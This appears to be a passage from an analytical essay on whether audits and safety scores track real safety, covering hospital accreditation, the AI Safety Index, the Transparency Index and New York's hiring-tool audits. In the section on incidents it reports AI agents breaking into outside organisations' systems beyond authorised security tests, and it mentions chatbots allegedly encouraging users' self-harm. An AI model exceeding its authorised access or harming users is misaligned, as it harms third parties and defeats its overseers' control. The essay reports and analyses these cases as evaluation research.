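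Some of those studies compared hospitals by how fully they met the standards, and found significantly lower mortality where compliance was high than where it was low. A graded result may therefore be more informative than a certificate, which is the same for a hospital that barely passed and one that passed easily. But good management may produce both high compliance and low mortality, without either causing the other.

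Patient outcomes seem to depend little on which organisation accredits a hospital. *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes* (2026) compared hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission, the largest American accreditor, with those accredited by a rival, DNV. It found a significant difference in only one of 24 outcomes, deaths from heart failure, where Joint Commission hospitals did better. With 24 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, there is about a 71% chance of at least one significant result even if the two groups are identical.

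Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017), in *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals*, examined 1,984 hospitals from three weeks before an unannounced inspection to three weeks after it. Lam and colleagues report that mortality was lower among patients admitted during the inspection week, then returned to its previous level. The hospitals' equipment and written procedures didn't change for that one week, so the likeliest explanation is that staff worked differently while inspectors were there.

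### Using a measure and holding a certificate

ISO 9001 is an international standard for quality management, and a company can get certified by showing an outside auditor that it meets the standard. Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, compared California companies that adopted ISO 9001 with similar companies that didn't, in a sample of nearly 1,000. The adopters were far less likely to go out of business, and those that survived grew faster.

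These are good results for the companies, but a company can survive and grow without making anything safer. Matching also can't rule out that the adopters were already better managed or expected to expand, since a business about to close has little reason to pay for a certificate.

The findings from hospitals and workplaces fit together better once the use of a measure is separated from certification:

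| Study | What differed between the groups | Use or certification | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight hospitals | A checklist with training and feedback | Use | Fewer deaths and complications |
| Ontario | Before and after hospitals adopted a checklist | Reported use | No significant change in either |
| Dutch hospital | Whether a team completed the checklist | Use | Fewer deaths after full completion, probably in part because the patients differed |
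| American hospitals | Private accreditation or state inspection | Certification | No significant difference in deaths, slightly fewer readmissions |
| Compliance studies | How fully hospitals met the standards | Graded compliance | Fewer deaths in some studies and no difference in others |
| Inspection weeks | Whether inspectors were present | Conduct under observation | Fewer deaths during that week only |
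| Californian companies | Adoption of ISO 9001 | Certification | Better survival and growth |

The biggest improvements in patients' health came where researchers had watched or recorded what staff did. The evidence is weakest for certificates and self-reported use, which most resemble the documents that AI auditors score. Documentation may still help, since several studies point to a modest benefit and all of them have serious weaknesses. But the evidence suggests that auditors shouldn't expect a record of a measure to bring the results that the measure produced in a closely supervised trial.

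### Grades for AI companies

The AI Safety Index, which the Future of Life Institute published in July 2026, offers a chance to compare scores with failures at AI companies. The table shows each company's overall score, out of a maximum of 4.3, and its grades in three of the six domains:

| Company | Overall score | Safety Frameworks | Current Harms | Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B- | B- | B+ |
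| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | C- | D- | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | C- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | C- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | D- |

The institute describes Current Harms as covering demonstrated outcomes, while Safety Frameworks covers published policies. If good documents go with good outcomes, grades in the two domains should rise and fall together. Converting the letter grades to the institute's numerical scale gives a correlation of about 0.7, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship and 0 would be none.

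The evidence for documentation depends almost entirely on the top three companies. Among the other six, the correlation is only about 0.1. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had no published framework, yet both got a C- for Current Harms, while Meta had a framework and got a D-. Even with all nine companies, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.06 to 0.93.

The Current Harms grades are also an imperfect measure of harm, because watermarking and military use count towards them. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers called the domain "not a fully representative assessment of current harm". The institute says it probably understates the true scope of harm because it relies on benchmarks and documented incidents. Some experts may have graded both domains, so a good impression of a company's framework could have influenced their view of its record.

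### Incidents at the highest-scoring companies

Two striking failures in 2026 happened at companies near the top of the table. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations without permission during misconfigured security tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Earlier in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during another security test. METR investigated the attack and reported in August that about 700 agents had taken part.

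Someone could conclude from these cases that high scores are worthless, or even that they go with more danger. But the number of incidents that become public depends on much more than how careful a company is:

expected public incidents = exposure × incident rate × chance of detection × chance of disclosure

Exposure is the amount of activity in which something could go wrong, such as the number of hours for which a company's agents run with access to other computers. Suppose Company A runs agents for 10 million hours a year and has one incident for every 2 million hours. It detects 80% of its incidents and discloses all of those. Company B runs agents for 1 million hours, has one incident for every 500,000 hours, detects a quarter of them and discloses half of what it detects:

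| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-hours | 10 million | 1 million |
| Incidents per million hours | 0.5 | 2 |
| Expected incidents | 5 | 2 |
| Chance that the company detects an incident | 80% | 25% |
| Chance that it discloses a detected incident | 100% | 50% |
| Expected public incidents | 4 | 0.25 |

Company B is four times as dangerous per hour of use, but it has about a 78% chance of having no public incidents in a year, while Company A will usually have several. Someone who only counted news reports would wrongly conclude that Company B is safer.

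Anthropic and OpenAI plausibly resemble Company A in several ways. They run some of the most capable agents, and a weaker agent in the same situation might not have been able to enter anyone's system. Both sets of incidents also happened during tests. A company that never runs security tests on its agents can't have an accident during one, although its customers may later discover what the agents can do. The Future of Life Institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment partly because of its broad set of tests, which is the kind of work in which this failure occurred.

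Companies can also raise their Information Sharing grade on the index by committing to report serious incidents and by having a record of doing so. Anthropic has the highest grade in that domain, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which are tied. If more transparent companies score higher and also reveal more of their failures, higher scores will go with more public incidents even if every company has the same underlying failure rate.

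Haynes and colleagues had to consider a small version of this problem. Their data collectors might have become better at recognising complications during the study, which would have made the checklist look less effective than it was. The researchers could train the data collectors and apply one set of definitions at all eight hospitals, but nobody has that kind of control over what AI companies look for and report.

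The Future of Life Institute describes a growing number of lawsuits against companies including OpenAI and Google. The suits allege that chatbots encouraged or affirmed users' self-harm before their suicides. A chatbot with far more users would probably face more lawsuits even if it were no more dangerous to each of them, so the companies can't be ranked by the number of lawsuits alone.

For these reasons, the incidents don't count strongly against the index, but they don't support it either. Companies with the best grades still failed to keep their agents inside authorised tests. Their overall grades were only a C+ and a C, and the institute never presented the companies as safe.

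### Which came first

The timing of the index also complicates the comparison. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June. Anthropic's incidents had begun by then, but the company didn't disclose them until eight weeks later, so the experts graded the company without knowing about them. The attack on Hugging Face happened in July, after the experts had received their evidence.

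To test whether scores predict failures, the evidence behind a score must be complete before the failure. The OpenAI case meets this condition, but the Anthropic case partly overlaps with the period the experts were grading. The previous edition of the index, from December 2025, came out before both failures. It gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ each, the highest grades among the eight companies that appear in both editions, so the puzzle remains even with the earlier scores.

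Later scores would cause a different problem. Incidents count towards the grades, so the next edition may mark a company down for what happened in 2026. A comparison of the new grades with the 2026 incidents would then show that low scores go with failures, but only because the failures had helped to determine the scores.

### A fair test

A fair test would use scores fixed before anyone sees the results. It would exclude items about past incidents or willingness to disclose them, since these are linked to the outcome by design. A test of documentation in particular would also separate the points for having a policy from the points for evidence that it works.

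She would then define what counts as an incident before collecting any data. "An agent gained access to a system that its operator had not authorised it to use" is much easier to apply consistently than "a serious safety failure". People who don't know the companies' scores should decide which events qualify.

The third requirement is a measure of exposure for each company, such as agent-hours or the number of tasks completed. Hospitals can report deaths per 100 operations because they know how many operations they performed. AI companies have comparable records of use, but outsiders generally can't see them. These figures should separate internal tests from customers' use, since both the risks and the precautions may differ.

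Capability matters as well, much as illness matters in a hospital study. A hospital that treats sicker patients may have more deaths despite giving better care, and a company with more capable agents may have more break-ins despite having better safeguards. The researcher could include both capability and the safety score in a model such as:

expected incidents = exposure × e^(a + b × score + c × capability)

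Here a sets the general rate, b shows how the rate changes with the score, and c shows how it changes with capability. If b is −0.69, each extra point on the safety score goes with half as many incidents for the same exposure and capability, because e^−0.69 is about 0.5. If b is close to zero, the score doesn't help predict incidents.

With only nine companies, a researcher would have difficulty separating the effect of documented safety measures from the effect of model capability, because the companies with the best safety grades also tend to have very capable models. She would learn more by comparing companies with similar models but different safety scores, or by tracking changes within one company over several years.

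Equal reporting is the hardest requirement to meet. Every company would need the same duty to look for incidents and report them, and outsiders would need some way to check. If a rule covered only disclosure, a company could avoid having anything to disclose by not looking. Investigators could estimate each company's detection rate by planting harmless test incidents, as auditors can plant harmful interactions to test a monitor.

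A comparison also needs enough incidents to detect a difference. Suppose two groups of companies have equal exposure and the high-scoring group has half the incident rate of the other. It would then account for a third of all incidents, instead of the half expected if the rates were equal. A researcher would need about 70 independent incidents in total to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. Several break-ins with one cause, such as a badly configured test, should count as little more than one incident.

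Researchers could also count near misses, which may be more common than serious incidents. An example is an agent that tries to leave its authorised environment and fails, causing no harm outside it. Researchers would have to check that companies with more near misses also have more serious incidents, since a company with excellent barriers could have many attempts that all fail.

Outsiders could avoid some of the reporting problem by giving every company's agents the same tasks in the same closed environment and counting how often they exceed their instructions. The agents would then have the same opportunities to fail, and their failures would be equally likely to be detected. But the environment would leave out much of what protects or endangers a system in practice, including the company's own staff.

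A randomised trial would test an individual measure better than any comparison between companies. Urbach and colleagues point out that researchers could have randomly assigned whole groups, such as hospitals, to use the surgical checklist or not, and that nobody had tested it this way when they wrote. A developer with many similar customers could test a new monitor this way by switching it on for a randomly chosen half of them and, three months later, for the rest. The bank and the other customers would have to check a random sample of letters in the same way throughout, so that the monitor's own alerts didn't change how many errors they found.

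## Whether scoring changes what developers do or only what they write

If researchers showed that developers with higher scores have fewer failures, banks might buy only from high scorers. That would give every developer a reason to raise its score in the easiest way it could find, and the link between scores and failures could then weaken. This would be an example of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that statistical relationships tend to break down once policymakers use them for control.

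In the earlier example, a log of backdoor scans raised the probability that a developer was careful from 50% to about 75%, because careless developers were far less likely than careful ones to have a log. If buyers started demanding logs and the share of careless developers with one rose from 30% to 85%, a log would raise that probability only to 51%. The careless developers would keep better records, but their models might be no safer.

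### Why rewarding records can reduce repairs

Holmström's informativeness principle supports giving credit for visible effort, but he and Paul Milgrom later showed that such credit can backfire. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) models an employee who divides her attention between several tasks, only some of which her employer can measure. Rewarding the measured tasks gives her a reason to spend less time on the others, because she could use that time to earn the reward. A teacher paid according to pupils' test scores, for instance, may spend less time encouraging their curiosity.

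An auditor can easily see a test report but has more difficulty seeing how hard a developer's staff worked to find and fix faults. Suppose a safety team has 100 hours a week. It spends f hours on finding and fixing faults and w hours on writing records, and it tries to maximise:

a√f + b√w

The square roots mean that each extra hour on a task is worth a little less than the one before. The team cares about repairs in proportion to a and about records in proportion to b. Its best division of time is:

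w ÷ f = (b ÷ a)²

If a is 3 and b is 1, the team spends 90 hours on faults and 10 on records. If a new scoring scheme raises b to 3, the team spends 50 hours on each. The developer's score goes up while repair work falls by almost half, even though the team cares about faults as much as before.

Writing reports takes time from repairs only because hours are scarce. If the developer could hire enough writers without taking money or attention away from repairs, the team could still spend 90 hours on faults. Reporting and repair may also support each other. An engineer who must attach real results to her report has to run the test first, and may discover faults. But if the scheme rewards clean reports, she has a reason not to search thoroughly.

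Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer who can't measure an important task may do better to pay a fixed wage than to reward the tasks it can measure. For an auditor, this would mean giving few or no points for records. The advice assumes that people do some of the unmeasured work without a reward. If a developer would fix nothing without outside pressure, scoring can't reduce its repair work, and a scheme that made it run tests would probably help.

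### What companies have improved

The most visible improvement is in the companies' documents. In its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published and updated fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached. The law may therefore have influenced these changes more than the scores did. The institute also thinks the frameworks have "weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear decision-makers.

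Meta rose from sixth place to fourth. The institute credits it with a more detailed account of how its models could cause harm, with rewards for outsiders who find flaws related to catastrophic risks, and with running more evaluations. Running more evaluations is a change in conduct, although the institute can't verify what companies tell it. The rise in rank is weaker evidence of such a change, because Meta's grade went up only from D to D+, while xAI, Z.ai and DeepSeek, which also had Ds in the previous edition, all fell. Meta would have reached fourth place even if its grade had stayed at D, because a D is worth 1.0 on the institute's scale and no company below Meta now scores more than 0.88.

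The most direct claim that companies respond to the index comes from its publisher. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, said that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" and pointed out that more than half of the companies had answered it, after little initial interest. But he named no practice that a company had changed, and answering the survey earns credit in the index even if a company changes nothing else. Companies that reject the criteria also have little reason to change their conduct to meet them. Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises models that customers can download and adapt with their own safety controls.

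Stelling and colleagues found another sign that what companies write can differ from what they do. On 24 of their 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company outside the five they regarded as leading in capability. The leading companies may have something to learn from the others, but companies with less capable models may also find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out.

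### Promises that companies weakened

According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or abandoned pledges to pause development if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause even if other developers did not when it released the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. One of the institute's reviewers thought this had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

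Anthropic published extensive reasons for the change. If the company would not have paused while its competitors continued, the new policy describes its intentions more accurately than the old one. But outsiders have lost a promise they could have held the company to. The change had little effect on Anthropic's standing in the index, where it kept its C+ and still had the best grade for its safety framework, perhaps because its closest rivals had also backed away from commitments.

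Other revisions came with less explanation. Stelling and colleagues compared two versions of the frameworks from xAI and Google DeepMind and concluded that some commitments had weakened without clear justification:

| Company | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Outside experts will test its safeguards by attacking them | xAI "may" give vetted outside experts unredacted versions of its publications |
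| xAI | It will notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases | It "may" notify law enforcement |
| Google DeepMind | One threshold refers to AI research moving substantially faster than in 2020–2024, for example twice as fast | The threshold refers only to "historical rates" |
| Google DeepMind | Three named councils oversee the process | An "appropriate governance function" oversees it |
| Google DeepMind | No provision about competitors' risks | It may justify a release by how little risk the model adds compared with competitors' models |

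These revisions may not reflect any change in practice, since a company can simplify its public documents while improving its internal work. But they are hard to explain as attempts to game the score. SaferAI scores "will" higher than "may", so a company trying to raise its score with little effort would have made its wording firmer. Both companies lost points on the affected criteria. Scoring made the retreat visible but evidently didn't put enough pressure on the companies to prevent it.

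xAI's release of Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, despite its commitment to share evaluation results, is a clearer case of practice falling short of a promise. The company's draft framework had also included specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks, and when xAI published the final framework in August, it left them out. Even so, Stelling and colleagues gave that framework 75% for its commitment to publish risk assessments, a mark that no other company beat. They were scoring the text, and the text does contain the commitment.

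The Future of Life Institute found that leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI make reassuring public statements that don't match their companies' commercial conduct or positions on legislation. It calls stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". This is the judgement of a group that campaigns for stronger action on AI risk, not a measured correlation. Yet in the institute's own scoring, some companies without a safety framework received slightly higher grades for having signed voluntary commitments, which one reviewer dismissed as generic.

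### A lower average that is hard to interpret

A longer series of scores might show whether companies improve under repeated scrutiny. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) is the third edition of a project that scores AI developers on 100 indicators of how much they disclose. Its 13 companies averaged 41, 17 points lower than the 2024 average and 4 points higher than the 2023 average. The drop since 2024 may not mean that companies became much more secretive in a year.

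But the researchers had changed the indicators for the first time. They added new subjects and made several existing indicators harder to satisfy, so a company could lose points without withdrawing any information. They also added four companies to the index: DeepSeek (which scored 32), Alibaba (26), xAI (14) and Midjourney (14). Without these four, the 2025 average would have been about 50. That figure still isn't directly comparable with the 2024 average of 58, which included companies that have since left the index.

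Nine companies appear in both editions, and seven of them scored lower in 2025. Mistral fell by 37 points, Meta by 29, OpenAI by 14, and the other four by less than 10. IBM and Writer rose. Comparing only these nine companies removes the effect of the newcomers but not the effect of the harder indicators.

Companies also cooperated less in 2025, when only 30% of those the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report on their own transparency, down from 74% in 2024. The researchers compiled the initial reports for Mistral and Anthropic themselves, and may have missed information that the companies would have supplied. This could explain part of the fall in Mistral's score, though Anthropic lost fewer than 10 points.

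The rise from 37 to 58 between the first two editions is better evidence that scoring can change behaviour. The indicators stayed the same, although the list of companies changed, and companies disclosed information in response to the researchers' requests. Disclosure is an unusual case because the score measures the act of writing something down. Yet Stanford CRFM raised the standard in 2025 to ensure disclosures were useful, which suggests that companies had earned some points for information of little use.

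A scorer who changes her criteria can keep scores comparable across years by applying both the old and new criteria for one year. If a company's score falls from 60 to 45 under the new criteria but stays at 60 under the old ones, the change in criteria caused the whole fall.

### New York's audits of hiring tools

Companies can satisfy an audit narrowly even when it scores outcomes such as error rates, which a developer can't lower just by writing about them. New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, is an example. An employer that uses certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor check them for race and sex bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants that it uses the tool.

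If the tool selects candidates, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate, then divides it by the rate of the most selected group to get an impact ratio. If a tool advances 30 of 100 men and 21 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 21% divided by 30%, or 0.7. US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, which is known as the four-fifths rule. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer with a ratio of 0.1 can comply by publishing it.

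For tools that give candidates a score, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all candidates. Filippi and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that this measure can't reliably detect bias because it ignores how scores are distributed above and below the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio, which is the women's rate divided by the men's, is 1, so the audit shows no disparity. If the employer interviews the 20 highest scorers, and 18 of them are men, the impact ratio for interviews is 2 ÷ 18, or 0.11.

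Few employers seem to have published audits. Wright and colleagues (2024) report in *Null Compliance* that 155 students checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers may have broken the law, but an outsider can't tell, because the law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. The researchers call this uncertainty "null compliance".

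Employers also have a reason to avoid finding out whether their tools are biased, because a published audit could help someone sue them for discrimination. Wright and colleagues calculate that breaking Local Law 144 could cost an employer at most $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case can cost much more.

The audits that do exist are often hard to interpret. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected 116 of them for *Auditing the Audits*. Auditors may use test data when an employer has too little real data, and some of the audits relied on randomly generated scores. Others pooled data from several employers, so a reader couldn't tell how the tool performed at any one of them. Gerchick and colleagues warn of "discrimination-hacking", in which an auditor picks the data or model that gives the most flattering result.

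Missing information can also change the result. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants, and the law allows auditors to leave those applicants out of the calculation. Suppose a tool selects 50% of men and 45 of 100 women, for an impact ratio of 0.9. If another 50 applicants didn't state their sex, and all of them were women whom the tool rejected, the women's selection rate would be 45 ÷ 150, or 30%, and the ratio would be 0.6. Under similar worst-case assumptions, 70% of the impact ratios that Gerchick and colleagues examined could fall below 0.8. The share was 28% when they assumed instead that the applicants with missing data had the same mix of race and sex as the others.

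Still, employers did publish some unfavourable figures. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues also cite an earlier finding by Wright and colleagues that 96% of ratios were above that level. Both figures can be right because each audit contains many ratios. If an audit has 20 ratios and each has an independent 4% chance of being below 0.8, there is a 56% chance that at least one will be. Employers with worse results may also have chosen not to publish them.

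New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law has been weak. In a December 2025 audit, the state comptroller called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that, among 32 companies, the city had found a problem at one, while the state's auditors found 17 possible violations. The city has since agreed to follow most of the comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Their firm carries out the bias audits the law requires and would benefit from stricter enforcement.

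The law did change some employers' conduct. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some stopped using automated hiring tools. Whether applicants benefited depends on how fairly people made hiring decisions without the tools, and employers don't have to audit those decisions for bias.

### When a specific promise can cost money

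Firm, specific promises in a company's safety framework raise its SaferAI score, but they are also the ones that can most easily lead to a fine under laws such as California's SB 53.

Suppose a company is deciding whether to promise outside tests "before every release" or only "where appropriate". The firm wording raises its score on one criterion from 25% to 75%. If all 65 criteria counted equally, its total would rise by about 0.8 points. The company expects to release five models a year and to miss the tests for one release in ten, so it would break the promise about once every two years. If half of these breaches lead to a $1 million fine, the firm wording costs an average of $250,000 a year, while the vague wording costs almost nothing. A large AI company can easily afford the fines, but it may decide that 0.8 points aren't worth even a small legal risk.

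Fines probably don't fully explain why xAI and Google DeepMind weakened their wording, because both companies made the changes before SB 53 took effect. But as states begin to enforce such laws, scorers should expect more phrases such as "where appropriate". These phrases don't necessarily mean that safety has declined, since a company may keep doing the tests but stop promising them.

Legislators could reduce the problem by specifying a minimum that every framework must promise, so that a company can't escape liability by being vague. Scorers could reserve most of the points for promises that an independent auditor confirms the company has kept. Stelling and colleagues already do something similar on some criteria, rewarding outside audits because these can hold a company to account even without firm public commitments. They also suggest that companies publish a log explaining each change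 to their frameworks, which would help outsiders tell a correction from a retreat.

### Making scores harder to game

If a developer knows which records an auditor will ask for, it can prepare those and neglect the rest. Unannounced sampling makes neglect riskier. Suppose a developer has 40 measures and saves $50,000 for each one it skips. If the auditor names the five she will check in advance, the developer can carry out those five and skip the other 35. If she instead picks five at random after the work is due, each skipped measure has a 12.5% chance of discovery. Skipping a measure then saves money on average only if the penalty for it is below $50,000 ÷ 0.125, or $400,000.

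The brief fall in hospital deaths during inspection weeks suggests that the timing of the sample matters too. An auditor of an AI developer should therefore examine work that staff finished before they knew about the audit.

Rotating criteria would make it harder for developers to prepare only for known questions. An auditor could publish a pool of 50 criteria and use a different 20 each year, so that developers would have to work on all 50. Scores from different years would then no longer be comparable, as with the Transparency Index, but she could keep ten criteria fixed to measure the trend and rotate the other ten. Rotation can't help with work she is unable to measure, because it will never be in the pool, so developers would still have the incentive Holmström and Milgrom described to neglect it.

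Penalties for false records are necessary because a developer could otherwise invent the logs that the auditor samples. Even with these penalties, a developer could keep truthful records of a useless scan. Penalties that apply only to false records may also encourage companies to record less, just as employers in New York may prefer not to learn whether their tools are biased. Developers should therefore be required to keep certain records, with a penalty for missing ones large enough to deter them from hiding bad results.

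Auditors also need access to old records. Gerchick and colleagues found that some employers or auditors had replaced the previous year's audit with a new one at the same web address. They recommend that employers keep every version available and submit each audit to a public repository. This takes little effort, and the same practice would have made it easier to notice when companies quietly changed their safety frameworks.

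Staff are often the only people who know that a test was superficial or that a manager ignored its result, so protecting them from retaliation can reveal problems that no sample of documents would show. This is probably the most promising of these remedies for work that is hard to measure, but a company can adopt a whistleblowing policy mainly for appearance. The Future of Life Institute found that only Anthropic and OpenAI had published one, while Meta and Google DeepMind had shared some details of theirs or published related policies. Its reviewers thought the track records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba were inconsistent with their policies. Meta's policy was reasonable on paper, for example, but the company had enforced an agreement that stopped someone from criticising it.

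An auditor should therefore give few points for the policy itself. She could interview former employees, who no longer risk losing their jobs, and read their contracts to check that they are free to answer her.
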